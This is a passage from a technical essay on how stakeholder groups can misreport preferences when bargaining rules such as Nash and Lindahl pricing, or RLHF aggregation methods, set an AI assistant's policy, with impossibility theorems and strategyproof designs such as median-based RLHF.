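| 0.1 | 100% | 44% | 0.72 | 0.50 |

Honest reports would lead to the first row under Nash and the second under Kalai–Smorodinsky. When both groups lie, every row is an equilibrium outcome under either rule, so the choice of rule doesn't determine which row the groups will reach.

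There may be other equilibria too. With two parties, the market outcomes are the only equilibrium outcomes if both parties report linear utilities, but Gómez mentions that Sobel found a "non-pathological example" of an equilibrium with nonlinear reports.

The same market outcomes appear under relative utilitarianism, which isn't a bargaining rule. It scales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them up (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999, *Relative Utilitarianism*). Sobel (2001), in *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, shows that every constrained competitive allocation from equal incomes is an equilibrium outcome under this rule, for any number of parties. He also gives conditions under which these are the only equilibrium outcomes when parties don't randomize their reports.

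The lies that lead there can be quite different under this rule. If the patients report a utility of 1 − t for a caution setting of t, the doctors can claim a utility that rises in a straight line to 1 at a setting of 0.99 and then stays flat. The sum of the two reports is highest at 0.99, so the straight-line report that worked well for the patients under Nash now leaves them with almost nothing. An equal split is still an equilibrium if both groups claim to be completely satisfied with half. Above 0.5, the patients' reported utility then falls by 2 for each unit of caution, and no concave report by the doctors can rise fast enough to make up for it.

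### Paying for a shared good

In the diet and medication example, each group wants to control as many answers as possible. Other features of an assistant, such as how thoroughly the developer tests it for dangerous errors, may benefit both groups. Economists call something a public good if everyone gets the same amount of it. Kıbrıs extends the theory to public goods, which are more like a shared policy than divided private goods are.

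In his model, each party starts with some money, and none of the public good has been produced. Each unit of the good costs one unit of money. The parties bargain over how much to produce and who pays, and if they fail to agree, they keep their money.

In a Lindahl allocation, each party faces its own price per unit of a public good. The prices add up to the cost of a unit, and at those prices every party wants the same quantity. The prices must differ because everyone gets the same quantity of a public good, whereas buyers in an ordinary market pay the same price and choose different quantities. In the constrained version, no party can ask for more than everyone's combined money could provide.

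Suppose the doctors have a budget of 0.8 and the patients 0.2. Let y be spending on tests and x the money a group keeps. The doctors' utility is x^0.2 × y^0.8, and the patients' is x^0.6 × y^0.4. With utilities of this form, the doctors spend 80% of their money on testing at any price, and the patients spend 40%. The doctors therefore pay 0.64 and the patients 0.08, for a total of 0.72. Their Lindahl prices are 0.89 and 0.11.

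Kıbrıs proves that every constrained Lindahl allocation is an equilibrium outcome under any bargaining rule that is efficient and leaves nobody below their disagreement payoff. The theorem covers even a rule that gives one party the best deal the other would accept. In the testing example, the doctors report that every unit of testing is worth 0.89 to them, and the patients report 0.11. These values add up to exactly the cost of a unit, so testing appears to create no surplus for the rule to divide, and each group appears indifferent between the agreement and no agreement.

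If the doctors change their report, the rule still can't leave the patients worse off according to their own report, so the patients will pay at most 0.11 per unit and the doctors must pay at least 0.89. At that price, 0.72 is already the amount the doctors like best. Their report is true at the margin, since one more unit would be worth 0.89 to them, but it falsely claims that earlier units were worth no more than that.

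The equilibrium can differ considerably from the honest outcome. With honest reports, the Nash rule would fund 0.6 of testing and leave the doctors with 0.1 and the patients with 0.3, more money than the patients started with. Both groups value an assistant without testing at zero, however much money they have, so who owned the money at the start doesn't affect this outcome. When both groups misreport, the outcome depends on initial ownership, and the doctors' true payoff rises from 0.42 to 0.53 while the patients' falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

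Kıbrıs also proves the reverse result under a condition he calls interiority, which requires each group to prefer any combination of some money and some of the public good to any combination that lacks either. Every equilibrium in linear reports is then a Lindahl allocation, for any number of groups. If the claimed values added up to less than the cost, there would be no testing, and a group could gain by raising its claim until the total equaled the cost. If they added up to more, at least one group would have no money left and could gain by lowering its claim.

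### When the Lindahl result fails

Without interiority, the outcome can be inefficient even though the rule always chooses one that is efficient according to the reports. In Kıbrıs's Example 10, two parties start with 0.5 each. The first has the same utility function as the doctors above. The second has a utility of x + 2y and would give up all its money for the public good, which violates interiority. If the first party claims that a unit is worth 2/7 or less, the rule favors the second party as far as possible. If it claims more, the rule favors the first.

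In one equilibrium, the first party claims exactly 2/7 and pays 0.2, and the second pays its entire 0.5, so production of the public good is 0.7. Under their true preferences, both would be better off if the first party paid another 0.1. But if the first party raises its claim, the rule switches to maximizing that party's reported payoff. Depending on the claim, this leads either to less of the public good or to so much that the first party has no money left.

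Example 13 uses a similar rule with a threshold of 3/4. The first party starts with 0.8 and has a utility of x^(1/3) × y^(2/3), and the second starts with 0.2 and has the same utility as before. The equilibrium produces 0.8 of the public good, which is efficient under the true utilities. But it isn't a Lindahl allocation, because the first party faces a price of 0.75 and would have chosen only about 0.71 at that price.

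Both examples rely on a rule that switches abruptly from favoring one party to favoring the other, which developers are unlikely to use. Kıbrıs shows that with two parties and a continuous rule, an equilibrium in linear reports is a constrained Lindahl allocation whenever the claims add up to at least the cost of the public good.

But if the claims add up to less than the cost, there can be an inefficient equilibrium even under an ordinary rule. Suppose a unit of testing costs 1 and is truly worth a constant 0.6 to each association, but each claims 0.3. Nobody funds any testing, even though the total benefit of 1.2 exceeds the cost. Neither association gains by raising its claim alone, because the other will pay at most 0.3, leaving it to pay 0.7 for something worth 0.6. This free-rider problem can arise under Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or the egalitarian rule.

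### From public goods to comparison labels

A group that supplies only comparison labels is the clearest example of a group with no private good to pay with. Its annotators can mark one answer as better than another, but they can't offer to cover part of the cost or compensate the other group. Without such payments, Lindahl prices have no role in reaching an agreement.

The earlier example of the worrying symptom shows what can happen when nobody can pay. As before, each group values its favorite (a diagnosis for the patients, a referral for the doctors) at 1, a description of the possible causes at 0.6, and anything else at 0. Suppose all these values are public except the one for the description, so groups can lie only about that one.

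If the two groups' reported values for the description add up to less than 1, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky both drop it and toss a coin between diagnosis and referral, which gives each group 0.5. If the values add up to more than 1, at least one group can gain by lowering its reported value. In one equilibrium, both report 0.5, ties go to the description, and each group gets 0.6, as it would with honest reports. In another, both report 0, and each gets only 0.5 because neither can restore the description by changing its own report. Other equilibria give one group as much as 0.67 and the other as little as 0.5. When both groups misreport, a good compromise can therefore survive or be lost under either rule.

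Reports based on comparison labels may not be concave either. The fitted utilities curve upward if annotators find the step from medium to high caution easier to judge than the step from none to medium. Unless the developer rules out non-concave reports, groups could aim for the much wider range of outcomes that Gómez found.

If the developer values policies by average reward, as Zhong and colleagues do, reports are linear, and so concave, in how often the assistant gives each answer. But the equilibria described by Sobel and Kıbrıs also require the groups to choose weights that match the market or Lindahl prices, which depend on the other groups' true preferences. A group that submits its labels once, without knowing much about the others, is unlikely to find those weights.

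Ties are also a problem. In the equilibrium where both associations report equal weights on diet and medication, the good outcome gives the doctors medication, which is worth 0.9 to them. The groups get this outcome in the theoretical game by naming it, but nobody asks them to in RLHF, where estimation error would break the tie. If the fitted utilities happened to show the doctors caring slightly more about diet than the patients do, the Nash rule would give the doctors diet, which is worth only 0.1 to them. The doctors could make this less likely by reporting more concern about medication, but the patients could then gain by changing their own report.

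### A fair outcome or an irrelevant rule

These theorems are encouraging if one trusts the market outcomes. With equal incomes, nobody envies anyone else's bundle. With a public good, everyone pays according to what the last unit is worth to them. Groups can reach efficient results even if none of them reports its utility function honestly to the developer.

But this case for letting every group lie assumes that every group can lie well. *Sincere and sophisticated players in an equal-income market* (Velez, 2015) studies the allocation of objects and money when some people report honestly and others strategically. The strategic participants take advantage of the honest ones and coordinate on the competitive allocations that suit them best. Honest participants usually still get more than their maximin payoff, the most they could guarantee themselves. A patients' association that can't afford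 an adviser on bargaining theory may well be the honest participant. A Lindahl outcome also takes the initial budgets as given, as in the testing example, where the patients did worse than under honest Nash bargaining.

The theorems more strongly support the less comforting conclusion that the choice of rule may matter very little. Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and relative utilitarianism can all lead to the same market outcomes. Lahiri (1989), in *Coalitional Fairness and Distortion of Utilities*, found that a rule built on a different idea of fairness can too. A developer who chooses the Nash rule for its properties gets those properties only with respect to the reported preferences. What the groups get may depend more on their budgets, how ties are broken and which of many equilibria they reach than on the rule. The rule can still affect which equilibrium they reach, and it clearly matters when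 some groups are honest.

Computing the market outcome from the groups' reports wouldn't solve the problem, because groups can lie to a market rule too. Thomson (1979), in *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games*, recounts Hurwicz's result for two people trading two goods. Depending on how they misreport, the equilibrium can be the true market outcome, no trade at all, or one of many outcomes in between. Thomson finds that the Lindahl rule for public goods is, in a sense, just as open to manipulation. Since there may be no rule that is immune, he proposes comparing rules by how far misreporting can move the outcome from the one they were designed to produce.

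## Why no bargaining rule makes honesty always the best report

Thomson's proposal to compare rules by how far lies can move the outcome assumes that nobody will find a rule immune to lying. In voting theory, Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that every voting rule worth considering that doesn't involve chance will sometimes reward a false ballot. Later theorems extended the result to lotteries, to reported utilities and, in 2025, to RLHF.

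### From ballots to reported utilities

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that let each voter submit any ranking of the alternatives and then pick one winner without using chance. If at least three alternatives can win, then either someone can sometimes gain by misreporting, or the rule is dictatorial, meaning that one particular voter always gets their favorite among the possible winners. A majority vote between two alternatives avoids this problem, because a false vote can only help the alternative that the voter likes less.

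Asking for something other than rankings doesn't solve the problem. Gibbard's 1973 proof covers any kind of report and shows that only a trivial procedure can guarantee everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

An AI policy can involve chance, which slightly widens the options. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives two examples of strategyproof lotteries. One draws a ballot at random and follows its first choice. The other draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them.

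In the question about a worrying symptom, each group values its favorite behavior at 1 and the description of possible causes at 0.6. Drawing a ballot gives diagnosis or referral with equal probability, which is worth 0.5 to each group on average. If the developer draws two behaviors instead, the groups disagree about every pair. With ties broken by a coin toss, each behavior wins a third of the time and each group gets 0.53 on average. Both groups would do better with the description, which gives each of them 0.6. The second method can also reject a behavior that everyone ranks first out of three, because the draw leaves it out a third of the time.

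Gibbard proved that every strategyproof lottery based on rankings is, like these two, a random mixture of "unilateral" schemes, in which only one voter's ballot counts, and "duple" schemes, which can only choose between two fixed alternatives. If there are three or more alternatives and the developer also rules out any behavior that everyone ranks below some other behavior, only random dictatorships remain. These pick a voter by lot and follow that voter's first choice. If the developer also requires that no other lottery be better for everyone, only an ordinary dictatorship remains. Bargaining rules are supposed to meet this last requirement. The coin toss between diagnosis and referral doesn't meet it, since both groups would prefer the description.

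Rankings leave out strength of preference, which bargaining rules use. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) therefore drops the restriction to rankings and reaches the same mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. The result assumes finitely many alternatives, players and strategies. An annotator filling in 1,000 two-way comparison labels has finitely many strategies (2^1000), but a rule that accepts any number between 0 and 1 as a utility allows infinitely many.

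In an unpublished 1980 paper, Aanund Hylland studied rules that turn reported utility functions into lotteries over three or more alternatives, and that choose an alternative for certain if it is everyone's favorite. He proved that the only strategyproof rules of this kind are random dictatorships. Dutta, Peters and Sen gave a new proof in *Strategy-Proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (2007) and replaced a faulty step in it a year later.

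Hylland's theorem bears most directly on bargaining. In the symptom example, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all choose the description, which a random dictatorship would never choose because it is nobody's favorite. So each of the three rules must reward a lie in some situation, as earlier examples showed, and so must any new rule that a developer designs to find such compromises.

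The theorem does assume that a group could have any preferences. Even allowing groups to be indifferent between alternatives makes a difference. Gibbard mentions serial dictatorship, in which a second voter chooses among the first voter's tied favorites. In the earlier dispute where the doctors cared only about medication questions, the doctors would choose their style for those and leave diet to the patients. The Nash rule reaches the same agreement when reports are honest, but under serial dictatorship nobody can gain by lying. However, if the doctors cared even slightly about diet, they would decide that too, and the patients would get nothing.

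### The cost of honesty in RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues used these theorems to prove that a strategyproof RLHF method must sometimes perform very badly. Their Theorem 3.5 turns an election into a training problem with one prompt, where each alternative in the election becomes a possible answer. Each answer has its own feature, so a labeler can place any value on it. A labeler's favorite is worth 1, the second choice 1 − δ for some tiny δ, and the rest almost nothing.

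A strategyproof training method would give a strategyproof voting rule when applied to these problems. If the method doesn't use chance, that rule must either be dictatorial or have at most two possible winners, and both turn out badly:

- Suppose the first labeler is a dictator who likes answer A best and B almost as much. The other k − 1 labelers like B best and A least. The method picks A, and average utility is 1/k. Answer B would have given almost 1.
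- Suppose the method can only ever choose between two answers. If everyone happens to like those two least, average utility is close to 0, when it could have been 1.

The worst-case loss is therefore at least (k − 1)/k. Equivalently, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case (Corollary 3.6), which is half with two labelers and a tenth with ten. More data can't help, because the bound holds even when the method knows every reported preference exactly.

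At one point the proof assumes at least four labelers (k ≥ 4), but that step seems to need four answers instead. It requires a case where both permitted answers are outside every labeler's top two, which is impossible with only three answers. With four answers, the bound holds for two labelers, so it applies to the patients and the doctors.

For methods that use chance, the proof gives each labeler a private favorite and makes one shared answer everybody's second choice. A randomly chosen dictator picks a private favorite, worth about 1/k on average, when the shared answer would have given everyone nearly 1. This half of the proof has a gap because it treats strategyproof lotteries as mixtures of dictatorial and duple schemes, but Gibbard proved only that they are mixtures of unilateral and duple ones. A unilateral scheme might let one labeler choose from a short list that includes the shared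 answer but none of the private favorites, and that labeler would choose the shared answer. The bound still seems to hold if each labeler has many private favorites, because a list fixed in advance can't reliably include the shared answer and leave out every private favorite.

The size of the loss also depends on the utility scale. The figure of (k − 1)/k assumes that a favorite answer is worth 1, so multiplying all utilities by ten multiplies the loss by ten. Multiplying utilities doesn't affect the ratio of 1/k, but that ratio depends on where zero is. If no answer is worth less than 0, a random dictatorship that gives all k labelers an equal chance always achieves at least 1/k of the best possible welfare, since each labeler gets their own favorite 1/k of the time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* measures utility from a different baseline, a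 model that chooses between answers at random, so a labeler's utility can be negative. On that scale, a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare when a few people feel strongly about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite.

Losses may be smaller with real preferences. The same paper tested a random dictatorship on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers. The rule lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare, and less where people agreed more.

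Theorem 3.5 compares methods by average utility, which none of the three bargaining rules maximizes, but its worst cases are also bad by the standards of those rules. With two labelers and a shared answer worth almost 1 to both, all three rules choose that answer, while a random dictatorship gives each labeler about 0.5. The theorem doesn't establish how far a strategyproof rule must fall short of the Nash solution in less extreme cases. If the shared answer were worth only 0.5 to each labeler, a random dictatorship would give them as much as that answer would.

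A random dictatorship also protects each group about as well as the bargaining rules do. If every group finds every behavior at least as good as no agreement, letting one of k groups, drawn by lot, choose the behavior gives each group an expected payoff of at least 1/k of its ideal. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules guarantee an honest group the same minimum when others lie. These rules can exceed that minimum by selecting compromises, but doing so requires information about how much each group values them.

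### The menu test

*Algorithmic Impact* also sets out a test, adapted from work by Barberà and Peleg in 1990, that helps explain why lies succeed under some rules and fail under others. With everyone else's reports held fixed, a group's menu is the set of policies it can bring about by varying its own report. A rule is strategyproof exactly when an honest report always gets each group the policy it likes best on its menu.

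For any given reports from the others, a group has a menu of outcomes it can reach by changing its own report. Honesty is always the group's best report exactly when it always leads to the outcome the group likes best on that menu. If an honest report led to anything less, the group could do better by submitting the report that leads to the best outcome. If an honest report always leads to the best outcome, no lie can do better, because every lie leads to something on the same menu.

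When three groups choose between two answers by majority vote, a group's menu, meaning the outcomes it can get by changing its report, depends on how the other two vote. The menu contains only their choice if they agree and both answers if they disagree, in which case the group gets the one it votes for. In a random dictatorship with two groups, doctors and patients, the patients' menu contains every policy that follows the doctors' favorite half the time and does anything at all the other half. An honest report gets the patients the policy they like most on that menu.

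The Nash solution fails the test in the two-labeler example, where a balanced answer and a blunt one are worth 1/2 and 3/4 to the patients, and 1/2 and 0 to the doctors. Suppose the patients claim that a balanced answer is worth a fraction f of a blunt one. If the doctors are honest and no agreement is worth 0, the Nash rule gives blunt answers with probability

q = (1 − 2f) / (2(1 − f))

when f is below 1/2, and never gives them otherwise. If the patients can't claim that an answer is worse than no agreement, their menu contains every q from 0 to 1/2. They like q = 1/2 best and can get it by claiming that f is 0, as their earlier lie did in effect. The truth is that f is 2/3, and an honest report gets them q = 0, the item they like least.

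A developer can't fix this by automatically giving the patients the best item on their menu. If that menu never changes, the patients alone decide the policy. If it depends on what the doctors report, the doctors will submit whichever report keeps blunt answers off it. To remove both groups' reasons to lie, a single policy would have to be the best item on both menus, but the two groups want opposite things.

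The test doesn't list all the strategyproof rules. *Algorithmic Impact* notes that finding such a list is a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a finite set of alternatives. But the paper's model allows strategyproof rules other than random dictatorships, because it treats an assistant's work as a long series of choices between two answers and assumes that utilities add up across them. The construction in Theorem 3.5 has a single prompt with at least four answers, so it allows any pattern of preferences. A later section covers what a developer can do with the structure of two-answer choices and additive utilities.

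### Honesty that is best on average

Economists often use a weaker requirement than strategyproofness, called Bayesian incentive compatibility. It requires that honesty be a group's best report on average, given what the group believes about the others and assuming the others are honest. Van Damme and Lang applied this requirement to reports about fallbacks.

The Nash rule doesn't meet even this standard, although it comes closer. In the symptom example, suppose everyone knows which behaviors each group prefers, but each group alone knows how much it values the description. Suppose also that the patients think the doctors' value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and expect the doctors to report it honestly. The patients' best report under the Nash rule then depends on their own value.

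| Patients' true value for the description | Best report | Average payoff from honesty | Average payoff from the best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.500 | 0.525 |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.555 | 0.568 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.688 | 0.688 |

Patients who value the description at more than about 0.64 do best by being honest, because a low report risks losing a compromise they like. Those with lower values should understate them, but they gain little. If patients with a value of 0.6 knew that the doctors' value was also 0.6, they could claim slightly more than 0.4 and raise their payoff from 0.60 to 0.67. Not knowing the doctors' value cuts that gain from 0.067 to 0.013. (These are the best reports against honest doctors. If the doctors understate their value too, the patients' best report changes.)

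*Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem* (Myerson, 1979) builds honesty into the bargaining rule, using a result now called the revelation principle. Suppose groups reach an equilibrium under some procedure by shading their reports in a predictable way. A mediator could collect honest reports, shade them in the same way on each group's behalf, and get the same outcome, leaving no group with a reason to lie. A designer can therefore consider only procedures under which honesty is best on average and still achieve anything another procedure could.

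Myerson then applies Nash's idea to that smaller set, choosing the honest procedure that maximizes a product of expected gains. The product has a factor for every type of each group, such as doctors who value the description highly and doctors who don't, and more probable types count for more. A developer using this solution would need to know how likely each type is and what the groups believe about one another. The result may also be worse for everyone than the agreement they would reach if all preferences were public.

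### What private preferences cost

Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient Compromising*, study almost exactly the symptom example, in which two parties have opposite rankings, both rank a compromise second, and there are no payments. If either party gets its favorite, their payoffs add up to 1, so the ideal rule would choose the compromise whenever the values they place on it add up to more than 1. Börgers and Postl show that no rule can do this while making honesty best on average.

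The reason is easy to work out if each group's value v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1:

1. Under the ideal rule, a group with value v gets the compromise with probability v, the chance that the other group's value is above 1 − v.
2. If honesty is best, a small increase in v must raise the group's average payoff at a rate equal to that probability. A group with value v therefore averages v²/2 more than a group with value 0.
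3. The compromise alone is worth v × v = v² to the group. Its chance of getting its favorite behavior must therefore be v²/2 lower than that of a group with value 0.
4. The ideal rule chooses one of the two favorites half the time, so each group's chance of getting its own must average 1/4. The reduction of v²/2 averages 1/6, so a group with value 0 must start from 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.
5. A group with value 1 would then need a chance of 5/12 − 1/2, or −1/12.

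A group gets a higher chance of the compromise by giving up some of its chance of getting its favorite. A group that always gets the compromise has no such chance left to give up, so the ideal rule can't take enough from it to stop other groups from falsely reporting the same preferences.

A cruder rule avoids the problem. The developer asks each group whether it would prefer the description to a coin toss between diagnosis and referral, then uses the description if both say yes and tosses the coin otherwise. Each group does best by answering honestly whatever the other group says, so the rule is strategyproof. The impossibility theorems don't apply because everyone already knows the groups' rankings. The groups' payoffs add up to 1.125 on average, compared with 1 for the coin toss and 1.167 for the ideal rule, so the cruder rule achieves three quarters of the possible improvement.

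It also misses some good compromises. If the patients value the description at 0.95 and the doctors value it at 0.4, the doctors will reject it, and each group gets 0.5 from the coin toss. A policy that gives the description five times in six and a referral otherwise would be as good for the doctors as the coin toss and would raise the patients' payoff to 0.79. Finding that policy requires knowing how much each group values the description, and groups would misreport that if it affected the policy.

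Money doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose the doctors control the assistant's style and could sell that control to the patients' association. Each group knows how much control is worth to itself but not to the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that if the ranges of possible buyer and seller values overlap, no procedure can ensure that a sale happens whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, and only then. The theorem assumes that the two private values are independent, that both parties take part voluntarily, that each does best on average by being honest, and that nobody outside the deal adds money.

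If the value and the cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best procedure produces a sale only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. That captures 84% of the possible gains from trade. A simple sealed-bid procedure can do this well. The buyer writes down a bid and the seller an asking price, and if the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12, and a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. If control is worth 0.5 to the patients and costs the doctors 0.3, the patients bid 0.42 and the doctors ask for 0.45, so they don't trade, even though a sale at 0.4 would have left both better off.

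In *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism*, Radner and Schotter (1989) had people trade through sealed bids of this kind in a laboratory. Participants shaded their bids in roughly the straight-line pattern of this equilibrium and still captured most of the available gains. People evidently do misreport when a formula rewards it, but moderate shading need not ruin the outcome. This is only indirect evidence about groups that supply labels without payment, because the experiment involved two parties trading for money.

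### Whether the incentive fades with numbers

Whether one labeler among a thousand has much reason to lie depends on the bargaining rule. Suppose half the labelers want more caution and have a true utility of √t, and the other half want less and have a true utility of √(1 − t). If everyone reports honestly, every rule gives a setting of 0.5. Suppose one labeler who wants more caution reports a linear utility instead, which is the lie about risk that Crawford and Varian analyzed for two parties. With k labelers, this lie moves the Nash setting from 0.5 to (k + 2)/(2k + 2).

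| Who lies | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 2 labelers | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| One of 10 | 0.545 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| One of 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| All 500 on one side, out of 1,000 | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

Under the Nash rule, the liar's influence shrinks roughly in proportion as the number of labelers grows. The gain in true utility falls from 0.109 with two labelers to less than 0.0004 with a thousand. Under the other two rules, the influence doesn't shrink, because they depend only on the person who seems worst off, and one false report can make a labeler seem so. Scaling down is even worse under the egalitarian rule, where one labeler in a thousand could move the setting as far as a whole association could. The grouping step in MaxMin-RLHF should make this harder for one person, but not for an organized group.

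The worst-case loss in Theorem 3.5 is what a developer gives up by making lies completely unprofitable, and it grows with the number of labelers. The table instead shows how much a liar gains when the developer doesn't try to prevent lying, so the two results don't conflict. With a thousand labelers and a Nash rule, that gain is 0.0004, which a developer might reasonably accept to keep the better policy.

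Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example in which one dissenter's exaggeration ruins a rule that adds up utilities, however many labelers there are. The result holds at any size because the other labelers' preferences get weaker as their number grows. With k labelers, each of the others has a preference only 1/(k − 1) as strong as the maximum, so one person who claims the maximum can always match everyone else combined. If the others felt as strongly as the rule allows, one liar couldn't outweigh them. The example is a good reason to limit how much any one person's reported utilities can count, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary labelers in a large pool have much to gain from lying.

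The last row of the table applies to the two associations. Each may supply 500 annotators, but if the annotators follow their association's instructions, the bargain has only two players, and each association can gain as much as if it had submitted a single report. Even if a developer achieved strategyproofness for individual labelers, it wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it only ensures that nobody can gain by lying on their own.

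## Limiting manipulation by restricting what groups can report

The impossibility theorems apply when groups may report any preferences at all, but a developer can restrict what groups report. If the developer doesn't ask groups how they feel about gambles, no group can gain by lying about it, but the rule can't take their actual attitudes into account either. Economists and AI researchers have proposed several designs of this kind, each of which leaves out some of the information that a bargaining rule would use.

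### Naming the fallback

The simplest restriction is to stop asking groups what they would do without an agreement. The developer announces that last year's model will stay in place if the talks fail, and uses that model's value to each group as that group's disagreement payoff. Claiming to have a good in-house alternative, or spending money to build one, then has no effect.

Naming a model also defeats one of the lies that groups can tell through comparison labels. In the earlier example, the designer added a constant of 2.5 to both groups' fitted utilities, and the patients won every question by labeling more consistently. Suppose the developer instead measures this constant by having annotators compare new answers with the old model's, and each group truly rates the old answers 2.5 below the new style it likes less. If the patients' annotators exaggerate every comparison fourfold, that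 gap grows to 10 for them. The Nash product is then four times as large for every policy, so the even split is still chosen.

The patients can still get their preferred style on every question by exaggerating selectively. They report that their own style is 2 better than the doctors', when the true gap is 0.5, and honestly report that the doctors' style is 2.5 better than the old answers. This gives the same product as before. Their labels would look ordinary. They would prefer their own style to the doctors' 88% of the time, the doctors' style to the old answers 92% of the time, and their own style to the old answers 99% of the time.

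So a named fallback fixes what happens without an agreement, but each group still reports what that outcome is worth to it and could misreport that value. The same problem appears in a proposal from *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, which maximizes total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a floor, such as what they would get from a model that chooses between answers at random. On a dataset of 2,387 annotators who compared language model answers, the floors worked as intended, and average welfare fell as they tightened. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people.

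The floor depends on each person's reported preferences, so people can move it. Suppose the assistant answers questions on diet and medication. Winning all the questions on either topic is worth 0.5 to the patients, while the doctors value winning all the diet questions at 1 and all the medication questions at 2. A random model would give the patients 0.5, so that is their floor. Giving them all the diet questions and no medication questions meets it with the least loss to the doctors. But if the patients claim that diet makes up only 34% of their concern, the diet questions no longer reach the floor, and the rule also gives them 24% of the medication questions. Their true payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.62.

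### Asking only which way to move

Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, go further and never ask for utilities. Their mediator starts from some policy and asks each party in which direction it would most like to move. A party needn't describe a direction in words. The mediator can propose small changes, record "yes", "no" or "indifferent", and estimate the direction from the answers. It uses the same kind of question to find each party's favorite policy. It then repeatedly moves the current policy x by a small step in the direction of

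Σ (distance from x to party i's favorite) × (party i's preferred direction)

The further the policy is from a party's favorite, the harder that party pulls on it. Under convexity and smoothness assumptions, the process settles at a policy such that no alternative is better for everyone.

Lying about attitudes to risk has no effect in this procedure. In the example with utilities of √t and √(1 − t), the doctors raised the Nash setting from 0.5 to 0.667 by reporting a linear utility. Here, the linear and square-root utilities both give the same direction, toward more caution. The doctors therefore pull with a force of 1 − t whichever they report, the patients pull back with a force of t, and the setting stays at 0.5. Gupta and colleagues prove that no increasing transformation of a party's utilities changes the result, and that no procedure based only on directions can always find the Nash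 or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because both depend on the curvature of the utilities, which directions leave out.

In one of their experiments, ten agents on a plane each wanted to be near the center and near their own kind. When the researchers distorted the utilities of half the agents, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions changed completely and favored that half, while the direction-based outcome stayed balanced. The direction-based formula doesn't use the disagreement payoff, so a party gains nothing by inflating it, but this also means that a party isn't guaranteed to do better than its fallback.

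The theorems assume that the reported directions are true, but a group can lie about them by pretending to have a more extreme favorite, which is about as easy as exaggerating a utility. With a single setting, the pulls balance at the average of the groups' stated favorites. If the doctors' true favorite is 0.7 and the patients' is 0.2, honest answers lead to 0.45. If the doctors answer every question as if they wanted a setting of 1, the result moves to 0.6. If the patients respond by pretending to want 0, it falls to 0.5.

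The method also depends on how the developer measures distance. If it used t² instead of t as the scale for caution, two groups with favorites of 0 and 1 would end up at a setting of 0.71. The result thus depends on the developer's choice of scale instead of the groups' utility scales, but the developer at least has no stake in the dispute. The method can also require many comparisons. In a second experiment, with ten investors sharing a portfolio, the researchers allowed up to 10,000 comparisons per investor at every step, and the number needed for an accurate result grew with the number of stocks. A developer would therefore have to apply the method to a handful of settings, such as caution and length, rather than to a language model's billions of parameters.

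Gupta and colleagues reject a simpler version in which every party pulls with equal force wherever the policy is. With two groups, the pulls cancel at every setting between their favorites, so a process that starts there doesn't move. This is unfair if the starting point suits one side, but it removes the reason to lie. The result is always the median of the two favorites and the starting point. If the process starts at 0.5, doctors who want 0.7 get 0.5 whether they claim 0.7 or 1, and claiming less than 0.5 makes things worse for them. With an odd number of groups, equal pulls lead to the median favorite, and again no group can bring the result closer to its favorite by misstating it. The impossibility theorems don't apply, because each group likes a setting less the further it is from that group's favorite.

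### Taking the median of reported preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues build an RLHF method on this property of medians, which they credit to Moulin. They call it Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a labeler's observed choices most probable. As in their earlier examples, a labeler's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The method has five steps:

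1. Fit each labeler's weights separately from that labeler's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the weights the labeler reported. The region shrinks as labels accumulate.
3. For every combination of weights from these regions, take the median weight on each feature.
4. Score each policy by its value under the least favorable of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

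The guarantee requires that the developer can set each feature to any value in its range, regardless of the others. If the weights are known exactly, the best policy then sets each feature to its maximum when the median weight is positive and to its minimum when it is negative. A labeler who wants more plainness and is outvoted already has a weight above the median, so raising it further does not change the median. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that honesty is exactly optimal in this case. It remains optimal if the labeler can state the weights directly and only the other labelers' weights have to be estimated.

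The remaining incentive comes from noise in a labeler's own comparisons, since an estimation error can flip a sign that a calculated lie would have kept. With n comparisons per labeler, d features and k labelers, the gain from lying is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here κ measures how poorly the comparisons a labeler saw cover the whole range of possible policies. If the patients' comparisons all vary in plainness and none vary in referrals, κ will be very large. Guarantees for RLHF usually need good coverage only of the best policy, but a lie could lead to any policy, so the data must cover them all. Labelers can't influence κ through their answers, because it depends only on which pairs the developer shows them. The constant in the bound has no stated value, so the bound gives only a rate of improvement. Reducing the bound to a tenth takes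 about a hundred times as many comparisons.

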